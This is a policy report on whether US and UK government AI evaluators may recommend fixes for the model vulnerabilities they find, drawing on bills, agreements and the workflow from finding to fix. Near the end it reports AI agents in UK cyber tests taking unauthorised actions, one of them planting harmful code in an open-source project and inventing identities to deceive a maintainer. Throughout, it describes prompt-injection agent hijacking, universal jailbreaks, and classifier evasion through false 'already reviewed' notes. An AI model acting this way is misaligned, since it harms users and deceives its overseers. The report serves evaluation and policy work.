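# Whether government AI evaluators may recommend fixes for the vulnerabilities they find, and what follows for disclosure and security

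## Government AI evaluators and what they can say about a weakness

A government AI evaluator is a government body that tests AI models, often before their release, for dangerous capabilities and weaknesses in their defences. The two best known are the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute. Staff at both try to make a company's model break the company's own rules, and they report the results to the company. Whether they should also recommend fixes is less settled. A report-only rule limits evaluators to findings, meaning records that a weakness exists and the evidence for it. This keeps government out of product design, but it also deprives the company of advice from people who have just spent hours or days attacking the product.

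### The American and British bodies

CAISI started in 2023, under President Biden, as the US AI Safety Institute. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency that develops measurement methods and voluntary standards. It reached its first testing agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI*. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it CAISI and, in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, presented the change as a break with regulation imposed "under the guise of national security". Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* described the core task, testing frontier models for cyber, biological and chemical weapons risks,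 as largely unchanged.

In September 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence" (ExecutiveGov, *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office*). The body's name has therefore changed again, and it is now officially the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), though almost everything written about it so far uses CAISI.

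Developers give CAISI access under voluntary agreements. On 5 May 2026, CAISI added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to its partners, which then included every major American frontier developer, according to Tom's Hardware. CAISI had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

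CAISI does this on very little money. Congress gave it $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the previous two years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts this year's funds at about $15 million because it counts half of a two-year, $10 million loan from a federal technology fund. A bill that the House science committee approved in June 2026 would provide $20 million a year, though its sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, thinks the center needs closer to $100 million. NIST's *Careers at CAISSI* describes six small teams and showed none of them hiring at the end of September 2026. By November, the center had no permanent director and had stopped publishing its research, and the White House had asked the center's officials to report informally to a White House office,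 according to former officials interviewed for the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026).

The UK's AI Security Institute dates from November 2023. It was part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology until July 2026, when the Prime Minister redistributed the department's functions and moved the institute to the Cabinet Office, according to the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026). The institute says it has £66 million in funding per financial year and more than 100 technical staff. In October 2026 the government announced a further £120 million, as The Straits Times reported in *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. Comparisons with the United States depend on whether they count the American loan. The Associated Press leaves it out and puts CAISI's budget at about an eighth of the British institute's, while Transformer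 includes it and says the British institute has almost six times the money and more than three times the staff.

The British institute also depends on developers' goodwill, because its agreements with them are voluntary. In September 2026 it disclosed that, according to Anthropic, no organisation outside the United States had access to the company's Mythos 5.1 model. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* reports that the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, confirmed the following month that the institute was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. A developer that dislikes how an evaluator uses its access can, at least in law, withdraw it.

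### Model vulnerabilities, dangerous capabilities and software flaws

A model vulnerability is a weakness in an AI model, or in the system around it, that lets someone make the model break its developer's security or safety rules. The most familiar kind is the jailbreak, a way of phrasing requests that gets a model to answer what it would otherwise refuse. A universal jailbreak works across a range of forbidden requests. Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body* reports that by December 2025 the UK institute had found a way around the protections of every system it had tested, but that the time its testers needed to find a universal jailbreak had grown from minutes to several hours over successive generations of models.

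A dangerous capability is something the model does well. In April, Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) described the institute's tests of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which found both a dangerous capability and a vulnerability. The model could complete a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take an expert an estimated 20 hours. The developer has no obvious patch to write for this capability, because nothing is broken and the same skill helps defenders test their networks. But the developer can control who uses it. Anthropic withheld its comparable Mythos model from general release. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to the public with safeguards meant to make it refuse worrying cyber requests from anyone OpenAI had not vetted.

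The institute's red team then found a universal jailbreak through those safeguards in six hours. The jailbreak is a model vulnerability, which OpenAI could try to fix. It was serious because of the model's hacking ability, and would have given an attacker very little on a model without that ability.

The two kinds of test also need different versions of the model. NIST says developers frequently give CAISI models with reduced or removed safeguards, so that refusals do not hide what the model can do. Testing such a version measures capability well but cannot show whether the missing safeguards would have held. CAISI's more than 40 evaluations were therefore not all searches for vulnerabilities, and some may have produced nothing a developer could patch.

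Vulnerabilities that AI models find in ordinary software are a different case, because the people who maintain and run the software have to fix them, and the AI model's developer has nothing of its own to fix. The Straits Times reported that AI models uncovered critical flaws in October 2026 in PHP, a programming language that runs a large share of the world's websites, and that governments and companies shut sites down on 22 October while they protected themselves. An evaluator may well find such a flaw while measuring how good a model is at hacking, and it then has to inform someone other than the model's developer.

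Lawmakers have not always distinguished vulnerabilities from capabilities. One 2024 Senate bill listed "autonomous offensive cyber capabilities" among the security vulnerabilities a federal testing programme would identify, as the Future of Life Institute's *FAIIA/AIARA Comparison Table* shows. If a law then required the evaluator to propose a remedy for every vulnerability, the evaluator would have to propose a patch for a capability.

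### Red-teaming and blue-teaming

Red-teaming means testing a system by attacking it as an adversary would. Blue-teaming means assessing a system's defences and supplying ways to strengthen them. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, similarly says that both expose weaknesses and that blue-teaming also provides mitigation techniques. An evaluator under a report-only rule is in effect a red team that may not recommend fixes for the weaknesses it finds.

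The UK institute describes its work as helping to fix weaknesses as well as finding them. Its mission statement on GOV.UK includes the words "develop and test mitigations", and Narayan has spoken of working with developers to "find vulnerabilities and fix them". Davies, a computer scientist on the institute's red team, gives a more modest account in The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), saying that companies "try to fix it, report something back to us". By that account, the companies make the fixes, but it is unclear how much the institute contributes to them.

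CAISI's public description is harder to interpret. Its task is to help "measure and improve the security" of AI systems, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. Its Agent Security team attacks AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks in many steps with little supervision, and writes guidelines for building them securely. These guidelines don't show that CAISI recommends fixes for what it finds, because a body could publish guidelines for a whole industry without ever telling a particular company how to repair a particular product.

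### Six levels of saying more

An evaluator can stop at several points between saying "there is a problem" and saying "you must do this." Suppose a company sells an AI agent that reads web pages for its user and can also search the user's email. An evaluator asks the agent to compare hotels. On one hotel's page, the evaluator has planted a passage meant for the agent rather than human readers. In some trials, the agent treats the passage as part of its instructions, finds the user's home address and travel dates in the mailbox, and sends them to an outside web address. This is agent hijacking, one of the risks NIST lists for the Agent Security team. The evaluator could tell the company any of the following, each adding to the one before.

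1. A weakness exists. "Text on a web page can cause your agent to send out its user's private data." The company learns that it has a problem and roughly how bad it is, but has to find the hole itself.
2. How to reproduce it. The evaluator hands over the test page, the task it set, the version and settings of the agent, a log of each step and the success rate, say 14 trials out of 50. The rate matters because a model can respond differently to the same input on different runs. The company can now watch the failure happen and can repeat the test after a repair. An attacker would find this material just as useful.
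3. Its likely cause. "The agent receives the user's request and the text of the page in one stream, with no reliable mark of which is which, and it can send data to an address it found on a page without asking the user."
4. A list of possible remedies. The company could train the model to ignore instructions that arrive inside web pages, limit the addresses to which the agent can send anything, ask the user before data leaves, or split the agent so that the part with access to the mailbox never sees raw page text. The evaluator offers these without ranking them.
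5. One recommended remedy. "Have the agent ask the user before it sends data to any address the user did not supply." This is a recommendation, which the company is legally free to refuse.
6. A binding remedy. The instruction is the same, but now the company must add the confirmation step, or must add it before it may release the agent.

Neither CAISI nor the UK institute can require anyone to fix a weakness. Nobody at the AI companies or elsewhere in the federal government has a legal duty to listen to CAISI, as Transformer points out, and the UK institute has no direct regulatory powers.

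### When the cause gives away the fix

A report-only rule clearly lets the evaluator describe the weakness and show how to reproduce it, and clearly forbids listing remedies or recommending one. Whether the evaluator may state the likely cause is less clear, because a diagnosis can imply a fix. In the example, the diagnosis ends with the words "without asking the user", and any engineer who reads them will think of asking the user, even though the evaluator hasn't proposed it.

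Diagnosing a weakness and recommending a fix overlap in more than wording, because the tests that establish a cause can also be tests of a remedy. An evaluator can guess at the cause from a log, but it is more reliable to change one thing and run the attack again. Suppose an agent leaks data in 14 of 50 trials. The evaluator then gets a version that asks the user before sending data, and with the test user declining every unexpected request, the leaks drop to none. With a version that marks page text as untrusted, they drop only to 9. These results are good evidence about the cause, but they also show how well each remedy worked. If the evaluator reports them, the company will read them as advice. If it leaves them out to stay within the rule, the company loses the best support for the diagnosis and may spend its effort on the weaker fix.

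How much the cause of a flaw reveals about the fix depends on the kind of flaw. In ordinary software, it can reveal nearly everything. A report that a program fails to check the length of an input before storing it, for example, effectively describes the patch. Model vulnerabilities are often vaguer. An outside evaluator who cannot see the training data may know only that a certain style of request gets past the model's refusals. Reporting that the refusal training does not cover this style of request implies more training, which the company would have thought of anyway.

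A good diagnosis can also suggest several fixes. The leak in the example requires both an agent that follows instructions on a page and an open route for the data to leave by, so removing either one would stop it. Which to remove depends on the drawbacks of each fix. Constant requests for confirmation slow the user down, and people learn to click through them. A short list of permitted addresses would stop the agent from booking at a hotel it has never dealt with. Retraining takes time and may make the agent worse at following directions on a page that the user does want it to follow. The company knows far more about how these drawbacks apply to its own product than the evaluator does.

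Once an evaluator has identified the cause of a weakness, listing possible remedies is often a small further step. Recommending one of them is usually a larger step, because it requires judging the product as well as the attack. If there has to be a boundary, it therefore fits more naturally between listing remedies and recommending one. An evaluator could still get around it by giving a list with only one serious option.

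## What laws, bills and agreements allow evaluators to say

The Commerce Department created CAISI by administrative decision, and no statute establishes it. CAISI works under NIST's general powers and the agreements it signs with developers. NIST's governing statute directs the agency to help industry improve the quality and reliability of its products, which is broad enough to cover advising an AI company on its safeguards. An agreement can provide for as much advice as CAISI and the developer want.

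The first agreements, which NIST announced in August 2024, did provide for advice. NIST said that it and the British institute planned to give Anthropic and OpenAI feedback on potential safety improvements to their models. Such feedback is at least a list of possible remedies (level 4 on the six-level scale), and it could include one recommended remedy (level 5). But NIST did not publish the agreements, so outsiders cannot check how much advice it promised the companies, or whether the May 2026 agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI promise the same. A new administration or a nervous company could also end the practice without a change in the law.

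President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 adds little on this point. It directs agencies to design a voluntary framework under which developers can give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that the order expressly does not authorise mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits. The government therefore cannot make a remedy a legal condition of release (level 6) under that framework, but it can still recommend one, because a recommendation that a company may refuse is not a licensing requirement.

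### H.R. 9363 and the word "improve"

Several bills would put CAISI into law. The one that has gone furthest is H.R. 9363, the *AI Security and Innovation Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), which Representative Obernolte and four colleagues introduced on 18 June 2026. It would set up a Center for AI Security and Innovation inside NIST, keeping the initials CAISI. The House Science Committee then adopted a substitute text, the *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). Under the substitute, the director's first duty is to "evaluate and improve security measures" for covered AI systems and to try to reduce the risk of their misuse. Covered systems are those with implications for national or economic security, and officials would have 180 days to write the exact definition.

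The duty covers seven named threats, including model jailbreaks, data leakage and "adversarial prompt injection", the technique behind agent hijacking. An agent that leaks its user's address after reading a hotel's web page involves both injection and leakage, so the center would have to test for that weakness. The bill has no clause on whether the center may then tell the developer to make the agent ask its user before sending data.

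Under the bill, the director "may submit assessments and recommendations directly" to the National Security Council, which coordinates security policy for the president, and to the White House science office. The clause does not mention developers. The center's duty to improve security could still imply a power to recommend fixes to them, or the clause could be read as a limit because it leaves them out, so that the center may give them only findings.

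The verb "improve" is the best argument for an implied power to recommend fixes. The center could not edit a company's model itself, and the bill gives it no power to order changes, so it could improve a company's security measures only through what it tells the company. "Improve" probably doesn't refer to publishing industry-wide guidelines, because a separate duty covers those and courts usually avoid a reading that makes one clause repeat another. Reporting findings alone can also improve security, since a company that learns of a vulnerability tends to fix it, but under this report-only reading "improve" adds almost nothing to "evaluate".

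Some of the bill's smaller clauses also suggest that the center may recommend fixes. The center must support the exchange of information between companies and federal agencies "to facilitate mitigation", and a suggested fix is information. The director may take any other action necessary for that purpose. The Commerce Secretary must also choose a director qualified to provide "advice and leadership" in carrying out the center's duties, although the bill does not specify who would receive the advice.

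The bill's history supports both sides. Its section on CAISI comes from a much longer discussion draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), which Obernolte released with Representative Lori Trahan on 4 June. In the draft, the center would write guidelines "for covered entities to evaluate and improve security measures", so the companies would make the improvements. H.R. 9363 uses nearly the same words but has the director evaluate and improve the measures. That change is hard to explain if the center was meant to stay further away from particular products.

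On the other side, the draft told the center to "measure and mitigate" national security risks and to build a blue-teaming capability. H.R. 9363 keeps the measuring, mentions mitigation only in connection with exchanging information, and omits blue-teaming. The loss of blue-teaming is weak evidence that anyone wanted to forbid advice, because the drafters were cutting duties of all kinds. The director had 27 separate duties in the draft and has seven in the substitute, and the cuts also removed work on watermarks and a list of high-priority occupations.

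The clause about the White House is weaker evidence for a limit on advice than it first appears. An office inside NIST would normally send its policy advice through the Commerce Department, so it needs permission to go to the National Security Council "directly", but not to talk to a company whose model it is testing under a voluntary agreement. The bill also lists specific prohibitions, and giving advice is not among them. It denies the director any "regulatory, rulemaking, or enforcement authority", bars publication of a company's information without consent, and stops governments from using that information to regulate the company.

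A body can have the power to advise without the power to regulate, and Congress often considers such bodies. The ROOT CAUSE Act, for example, would create a board to investigate major cyber incidents and suggest ways to prevent repeats, according to ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats*. The board could not regulate or enforce rules.

H.R. 9363 is therefore better read as permitting the center to recommend remedies to developers, but not requiring it to. The center's director would decide whether to do so, and a cautious one could cite the missing clause and share only findings. A company could ignore unwelcome advice and would have little to sue over, so a court might never settle the question.

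The committee's changes did not change it either. The 16 June text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026) already included the duty to "evaluate and improve security measures", though for all AI systems, not only covered ones. That text also told the director to publish standards and best practices after consulting developers, whereas under the substitute the center supports NIST's laboratories in that work. Both versions deny the director regulatory power, and the earlier one repeated this in a separate list of things the bill should not be read to do. Both also let the Commerce Secretary study whether the center needs additional authority. The substitute widens that study to "any other change" in the center's authority, which might matter later because such a change could include an express power to advise or an express ban.

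The House Science Committee reports that its members sent the bill to the full House by 29 votes to none. They had also adopted amendments from two Democrats, Bill Foster and Valerie Foushee (House Science Committee Democrats, *Full Committee Markup of Ten AI Bills*), so the version now before the House differs from the substitute. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that none of the committee's AI bills had reached the House floor by 17 September, but Obernolte thought a combined bill could get a vote in December.

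If the bill does not pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027, it lapses and must be reintroduced. Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The change in control need not end the effort. FedScoop reported that Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, said she would have supported an amendment to raise the center's budget to $100 million, which Obernolte offered and then withdrew.

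### Bills that provide for mitigation advice

S. 3952, the U.S. Senate's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), is much clearer. Senator Todd Young, a Republican, introduced it in February with one other Republican and two Democrats. It would establish CAISI by statute and task it with "establishing artificial intelligence blue-teaming capabilities". The bill defines blue-teaming as an effort to evaluate vulnerabilities in operation and "provide mitigation techniques" to entities that need an independent review of an AI system's security.

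An evaluator with that task may give a developer at least a list of possible remedies (level 4). The definition does not prohibit it from also saying which one it would choose (level 5), and it would be odd to list several remedies but refuse to say which works best when the company asks. The bill gives the center no new enforcement authority, so the company could reject all the remedies.

The bill requires the center to establish a blue-teaming capability, but not to offer a remedy with every finding. The techniques go to entities "who have a need" for an independent review, and the bill does not settle who decides which entities those are. If the developer decides, blue-teaming is a service it can request, but if the center decides, the center can offer advice to a company that never asked for it.

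S. 3952 also provides for general advice. The center would publish tools and voluntary guidelines to help people who maintain AI training systems find and mitigate vulnerabilities. It would also produce a toolkit for responding to cyber incidents, which may include "guidance on remediating" known weaknesses in AI systems. Such advice can help a company even if the center has never examined its product. An evaluator under a report-only rule could probably publish it too, as long as it was not in effect a fix for one company's model.

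Like the 2024 Senate bill, S. 3952 counts autonomous hacking ability as a security vulnerability. This does little harm in S. 3952 because it applies to a separate testing programme, which NIST would run with the Energy Department and which is meant to find vulnerabilities, not supply remedies.

The Great American AI Act draft has almost the same blue-teaming clause as S. 3952, "to support mitigation approaches", but does not define blue-teaming. The draft probably allows evaluators to list remedies, since blue-teaming usually includes help with defences, though supporting mitigation could be read as only giving developers better findings. Its most explicit provisions on advice concern government rather than developers. The center would advise the Commerce Secretary, the president and federal agencies, and could recommend new laws or rules based on reports by licensed private auditors.

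The draft will not become law in that form. Saxena reported that its drafters split it into 11 bills because as many as eight committees would have had to consider the whole. They put the rules for developers of the most powerful models in the FRONTIER Act, which they introduced in July. According to Lau and colleagues, Trahan was rewriting that bill in November and might go ahead without Obernolte.

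S. 3952 and H.R. 9363 are similar enough that Congress could combine them. Adding the Senate bill's definition of blue-teaming, and the duty to establish it, to the House bill would remove most of the doubt about whether evaluators may advise developers. Congress could instead rule out such advice with one sentence forbidding the director to propose changes to a company's system.

### Compulsory tests with optional remedies

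OpenAI has asked for an evaluator that recommends fixes. Its plan for federal law, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (June 2026), would require the most capable models to go through a CAISI evaluation before public release, but only once CAISI had enough expertise and capacity. CAISI's role would be to "conduct evaluations and recommend mitigations—not to approve or block deployments". This is a recommendation in the strict sense (level 5), and the plan is unusually clear that CAISI could give advice and the company could refuse it.

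The plan would require the developer to undergo the evaluation, then publish the findings and how it responded to them. If CAISI found the hotel-page leak and recommended a confirmation step, the company could release the agent without that step, but would have to disclose the leak and what it did about it. The plan does not separately require the company to publish a recommendation it rejected, so a company that chose a weaker fix could perhaps describe its response without revealing that the evaluator had preferred another.

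If CAISI missed a statutory deadline for any reason, including a lack of staff or hardware, the developer could release the model without penalty.

In an annotated critique of OpenAI's plan, also titled *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, Khan (2026) argued that "mandatory" in the plan comes close to meaning "advisory". Khan, who works at the Institute for Security and Technology, compared the arrangement to a well-funded government red team with a disclosure requirement attached. The arrangement goes slightly further than that, since a red team does not normally recommend mitigations, but the main objection stands. A developer that disagrees with CAISI can still release the model, restrained only by bad publicity beforehand and legal liability afterwards. Khan thought this workable for most risks but inadequate for catastrophic ones, because a lawsuit cannot undo a catastrophe.

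Khan also criticized the deadline. CAISI would be most likely to miss it when it had the most models to test, so the requirement would be weakest at those times. Khan suggested a time-limited extension, which would avoid this, though each extension would make a developer wait longer for CAISI. With CAISI's present budget and staff, the problem would probably arise early.

A company that expects regulation has an interest in an evaluator that cannot stop its releases, but not all developers have asked for the same thing. According to Khan, Anthropic proposed a testing regime eight days later, modelled on aviation safety, in which the government could block or reverse the release of models that fail. The government could block a release because of a finding and still leave the company to work out the remedy, so a rule that limits the evaluator to reporting its findings is compatible with another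 body having the power to block releases.

OpenAI has since moved somewhat towards stricter rules. In September, Lehane (2026), the company's chief global affairs officer, restated OpenAI's June plan in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* and asked Congress for mandatory national requirements before it adjourned. Lehane also called for shared standards on when AI development should slow or stop, and said the company would support serious bills even if it would have written them differently. Those could include a bill with a power to block, but Lehane did not endorse one.

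### Remedies as a condition of release

The American AI Security Act goes beyond OpenAI's plan. Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced it on 10 November 2026. The bill would make the National Security Agency (NSA) the evaluator. The NSA handles electronic intelligence and protects the US government's most sensitive networks. According to MeriTalk, the Commerce Department would write the regulations, and developers would have to give the NSA access to covered models before first release and before releasing substantially modified versions. They would also have to give it information about training, safety tests and release plans.

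The NSA would look for capabilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help someone make chemical, biological or radiological weapons. It would then make recommendations, and MeriTalk reported that release "would generally depend" on carrying them out. A recommendation that a developer must follow before releasing its product is in effect a binding remedy (level 6).

The review is about dangerous capabilities, so many of those remedies would not be patches. The NSA could recommend stronger refusals, account monitoring, or offering the model only to vetted customers. The last would determine who may buy the product. Advice that the developer could refuse would raise fewer difficulties, because the developer could weigh the lost sales itself.

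The review would take 30 days and could be extended once by another 30, as New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public* also reported. If the government did not finish in time, the developer could release the model. A release could still be delayed beyond the 60-day maximum for the review, because a company that received a recommendation on day 59 would have to carry it out. Adding a confirmation step might take days, while retraining a model to refuse a new class of requests and testing it again could take much longer.

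The deadline would also give the NSA a reason to recommend a remedy before it understood the cause of a problem. A remedy that the NSA proposed on time would bind the developer, but if the review ran over, the developer could release the model with no remedy at all. OpenAI's plan has a milder version of the same incentive, since the company could refuse a hurried recommendation from CAISI.

Gottheimer and Lawler's bill is with the House Energy and Commerce Committee and the Intelligence Committee. Its chances are hard to judge. Like H.R. 9363, it will lapse in January unless Congress passes it first.

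S. 2938, a U.S. Senate bill, would make testing compulsory without requiring developers to adopt remedies chosen by evaluators. The Energy Department would run an evaluation programme for advanced AI systems, and nobody could release such a system unless its developer met the bill's requirements, which include providing detailed information about training and architecture on request. Developers would have to cooperate with the evaluation to avoid a fine of at least $1 million a day.

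### The British and European evaluators

The UK institute, like CAISI, has no statute of its own. The government sets its remit, and the phrase "develop and test mitigations" in its mission statement covers everything up to a recommended remedy (level 5).

The lack of a statute matters less in Britain than in the United States. An American agency needs a legal basis for what it does, so people argue about what Congress meant by leaving something out. A British government department can generally give advice without specific legal authority, as long as no law forbids it. Since the institute tests models by agreement, the main limits on its advice are what the developer will accept and what the institute's staff know.

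The European Union's AI Act gives its evaluator much more power. Article 92 allows the AI Office, part of the European Commission, to evaluate general-purpose AI models for two purposes. The office may check whether a company complies with the Act when documents are not enough to tell, or investigate systemic risks, meaning risks of large-scale harm from the most capable models. The Commission can demand access to the model through its programming interface or other technical means, including the source code.

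Under Article 93, the Commission may then request that the company "implement mitigation measures" if the evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk. It may also request that the company restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. The word "request" is misleading, like "recommendation" in Gottheimer and Lawler's bill, because Article 101 allows the Commission to fine a company that ignores a request up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Such a request is therefore a binding remedy (level 6). The Commission has had these enforcement powers since 2 August 2026.

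The Act also offers a less forceful option: before requesting a measure, the AI Office may open a "structured dialogue" with the company under Article 93. If the company offers commitments that would reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter. The evaluator supplies the finding, and the company designs the fix. People who want evaluators only to report findings usually worry that officials will design products and force changes on companies. The European procedure shows that a government can force changes without doing much of the design.

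The AI Office may still suggest remedies during the dialogue. Its officials have to judge whether the commitments are good enough, and a company whose first offer falls short will want to know what would succeed. Any useful answer will at least hint at a recommendation.

### Where each text stands

None of these laws, bills and proposals expressly forbids an evaluator to recommend a fix to a developer. In the United States, a report-only rule is so far only one possible reading of H.R. 9363, which doesn't address the question, though Congress or CAISI's leadership could still adopt such a rule. The table shows the furthest level each text allows an evaluator to reach with a developer.

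| Text | Furthest level | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI's agreements with developers | List of remedies (4), perhaps one recommended remedy (5), judging by NIST's 2024 announcement | In force and voluntary; terms unpublished |
| H.R. 9363, House substitute | One recommended remedy (5) on the better reading; no further than the likely cause (3) if silence is a limit | Committee approved it 29–0 in June; no floor vote by mid-September |
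| S. 3952 | List of remedies (4), and probably one recommended remedy (5) | Introduced in February and sent to the Senate Commerce Committee |
| Great American AI Act draft | Probably a list of remedies (4); blue-teaming undefined | Authors split it into 11 bills |
| OpenAI's plan | One recommended remedy (5), after a compulsory test | Company proposal, restated in September |
| American AI Security Act | Binding remedy (6), unless the government misses its deadline | Introduced on 10 November; before two House committees |
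| UK institute's remit | One recommended remedy (5) | In operation, without a statute |
| EU AI Act, Articles 92 and 93 | Binding remedy (6) | In force; enforcement powers since 2 August |

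## How a finding becomes a fix

Finding and fixing a vulnerability takes eight steps: access, testing, reproduction, severity rating, handover, diagnosis, remedy and retest. A report-only rule applies mainly to the remedy. But an evaluator can only give good advice if it learned enough in the earlier steps, and the developer controls much of what it can learn.

### Access and testing

The developer begins with most of the knowledge. It knows how its safeguards fit together, which weaknesses it has already found and which version its customers will get. The evaluator knows more about attackers. In Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the company credited government testers with expertise in cybersecurity, intelligence analysis and threat modelling. (AISI is the usual abbreviation for the UK institute.)

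Developers have sometimes given government evaluators extensive information and access. In May 2025, the UK institute began testing OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025), the company gave the institute unreleased prototypes of the safeguards, models with some guardrails removed and its internal policy on biological misuse. The testers could read the reasoning of OpenAI's monitors, separate AI models that check conversations for misuse. OpenAI switched off some protections so that the testers could examine others, and disabled the system that bans accounts. Anthropic gave CAISI and the UK institute the design of its safeguards, a record of known vulnerabilities and live scores from its classifiers, smaller AI models that detect and block harmful content.

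An evaluator with this much access can see which part of the defence failed and may be able to suggest how to repair it. An evaluator with only a customer's access can report that a forbidden request got through, but has to guess why.

The timing of access also matters. Anthropic did not let the UK institute test Mythos 5.1 before releasing it in September 2026. Ticong (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* that a later test could still find problems, but too late for Anthropic to change the safeguards before launch.

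During testing, the evaluator learns things that the developer doesn't know. In July 2025, CAISI tested ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that browses websites and carries out tasks on a computer for its user. After studying an early version to learn how the system worked, CAISI attacked the released one and found two new vulnerabilities of the traditional software kind. At first, CAISI thought OpenAI's other protections made them useless to an attacker. But when it combined them with agent hijacking, the technique in the hotel-page example, the attack worked about half the time.

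A skilled attacker could have used the flaws to control the computer systems that ChatGPT Agent could reach in that session, and to impersonate the user on websites where the user had logged in. OpenAI did its own security testing, but this attack required expertise in both conventional hacking and AI agents, which CAISI's team had. The team used ChatGPT Agent itself to help find the flaws.

### Reproduction and severity

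A developer usually has to reproduce a vulnerability before fixing it. This is harder than with most software flaws because the same attack does not work on every run, so OpenAI reports success rates. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) gives two for GPT-5.6 Sol, the flagship of the model family OpenAI released in July. Attacks sent directly in chat by an automated attacker succeeded about 0.05% of the time. Malicious instructions hidden in content that an agent processed succeeded 3.77% of the time.

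Suppose an attack works 4% of the time and each attempt is independent. A developer that tries it 20 times has a 44% chance of never seeing it work, and might conclude that the evaluator made a mistake. An attacker who tries it 100 times has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once.

The evaluator therefore has to pass on the conditions of the test as well as the attack. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* lists what an outside assessment should disclose, including the system tested, the tools it could use, the testers' methods and resources, and the checks they made on their results. Only the evaluator knows all of this about its own test, but the developer is more likely to know whether the tested version matches the one customers use.

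Severity is harder to agree on. In June 2026, the US government learned that Amazon researchers had found a way around the safeguards of Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model. They had got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. The government responded with export controls, and Anthropic suspended the model for everyone. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes the jailbreak as minor. It reports that the company later found that several weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tried could write the same exploit code.

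Anthropic and several partners have since drafted a scale for rating such cases, from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical). It asks four questions:

- How far does the jailbreak take an attacker beyond the tools they already have?
- For how many kinds of attack does it work?
- How much effort does it take to turn it into a working attack?
- How easily can someone discover or obtain it?

A jailbreak's severity can change even if the model doesn't. Anthropic gives the example of a jailbreak that gets a model to find Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software. The jailbreak would have been serious in December 2021, when no other tool could find the flaw. Today it would rate 0, because every security scanner detects Log4Shell.

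The government evaluator and the developer each have some of the information needed to rate a vulnerability's severity. The evaluator may have intelligence about who wants this kind of help, while the developer can search its logs for signs that someone has already used the technique. The draft scale also allows a higher rating when there is no near-term fix, so rating severity can require the evaluator to consider remedies and judge how hard the vulnerability is to repair.

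A shared severity scale is still some way off. According to *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI was working with industry partners on a common rating system in September 2026. Anthropic already uses severity terms in its releases, and reported no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak for Fable 5.1.

### Handover and diagnosis

CAISI reported the ChatGPT Agent attack to OpenAI immediately, and OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day. CAISI had a working demonstration, and OpenAI's engineers knew the code. OpenAI doesn't mention any advice from CAISI on how to fix it, and the speed of the fix suggests its engineers needed little.

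In longer projects, testers hand over findings through regular discussion with the developer. OpenAI's staff met the UK institute's testers about once a week from May to August 2025, and their meetings included technical work to understand and address particular problems. Anthropic kept daily communication channels open with its government testers during critical phases. A report-only rule would be awkward in such exchanges, because an engineer who has just heard about an attack will naturally ask whether a certain change would stop it. The tester would have to decline to answer or offer to test the change and report the result.

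The two sides also need each other to diagnose a vulnerability. Government testers found they could get harmful content past Anthropic's early classifiers by adding false notes, such as a claim that a human had already reviewed the content. The testers knew which notes worked, and they could use the classifiers' scores to measure how much each change in wording mattered. Anthropic knew how it had trained the classifiers and could investigate why the notes worked.

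Sometimes the cause lies partly outside the model. In the UK institute's cyber tests, AI agents took 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 runs, and 17 of the actions involved Anthropic's Mythos 5. In one case, an agent tried to slip harmful code into a real open-source project and invented identities to win over a maintainer. The institute had deliberately given the agents internet access and turned off the developers' cyber safeguards, so it knew things about the test that Anthropic did not. Anthropic attributed the episode to failures in both security controls and the model's behaviour, Ticong reported, and tightened containment and monitoring.

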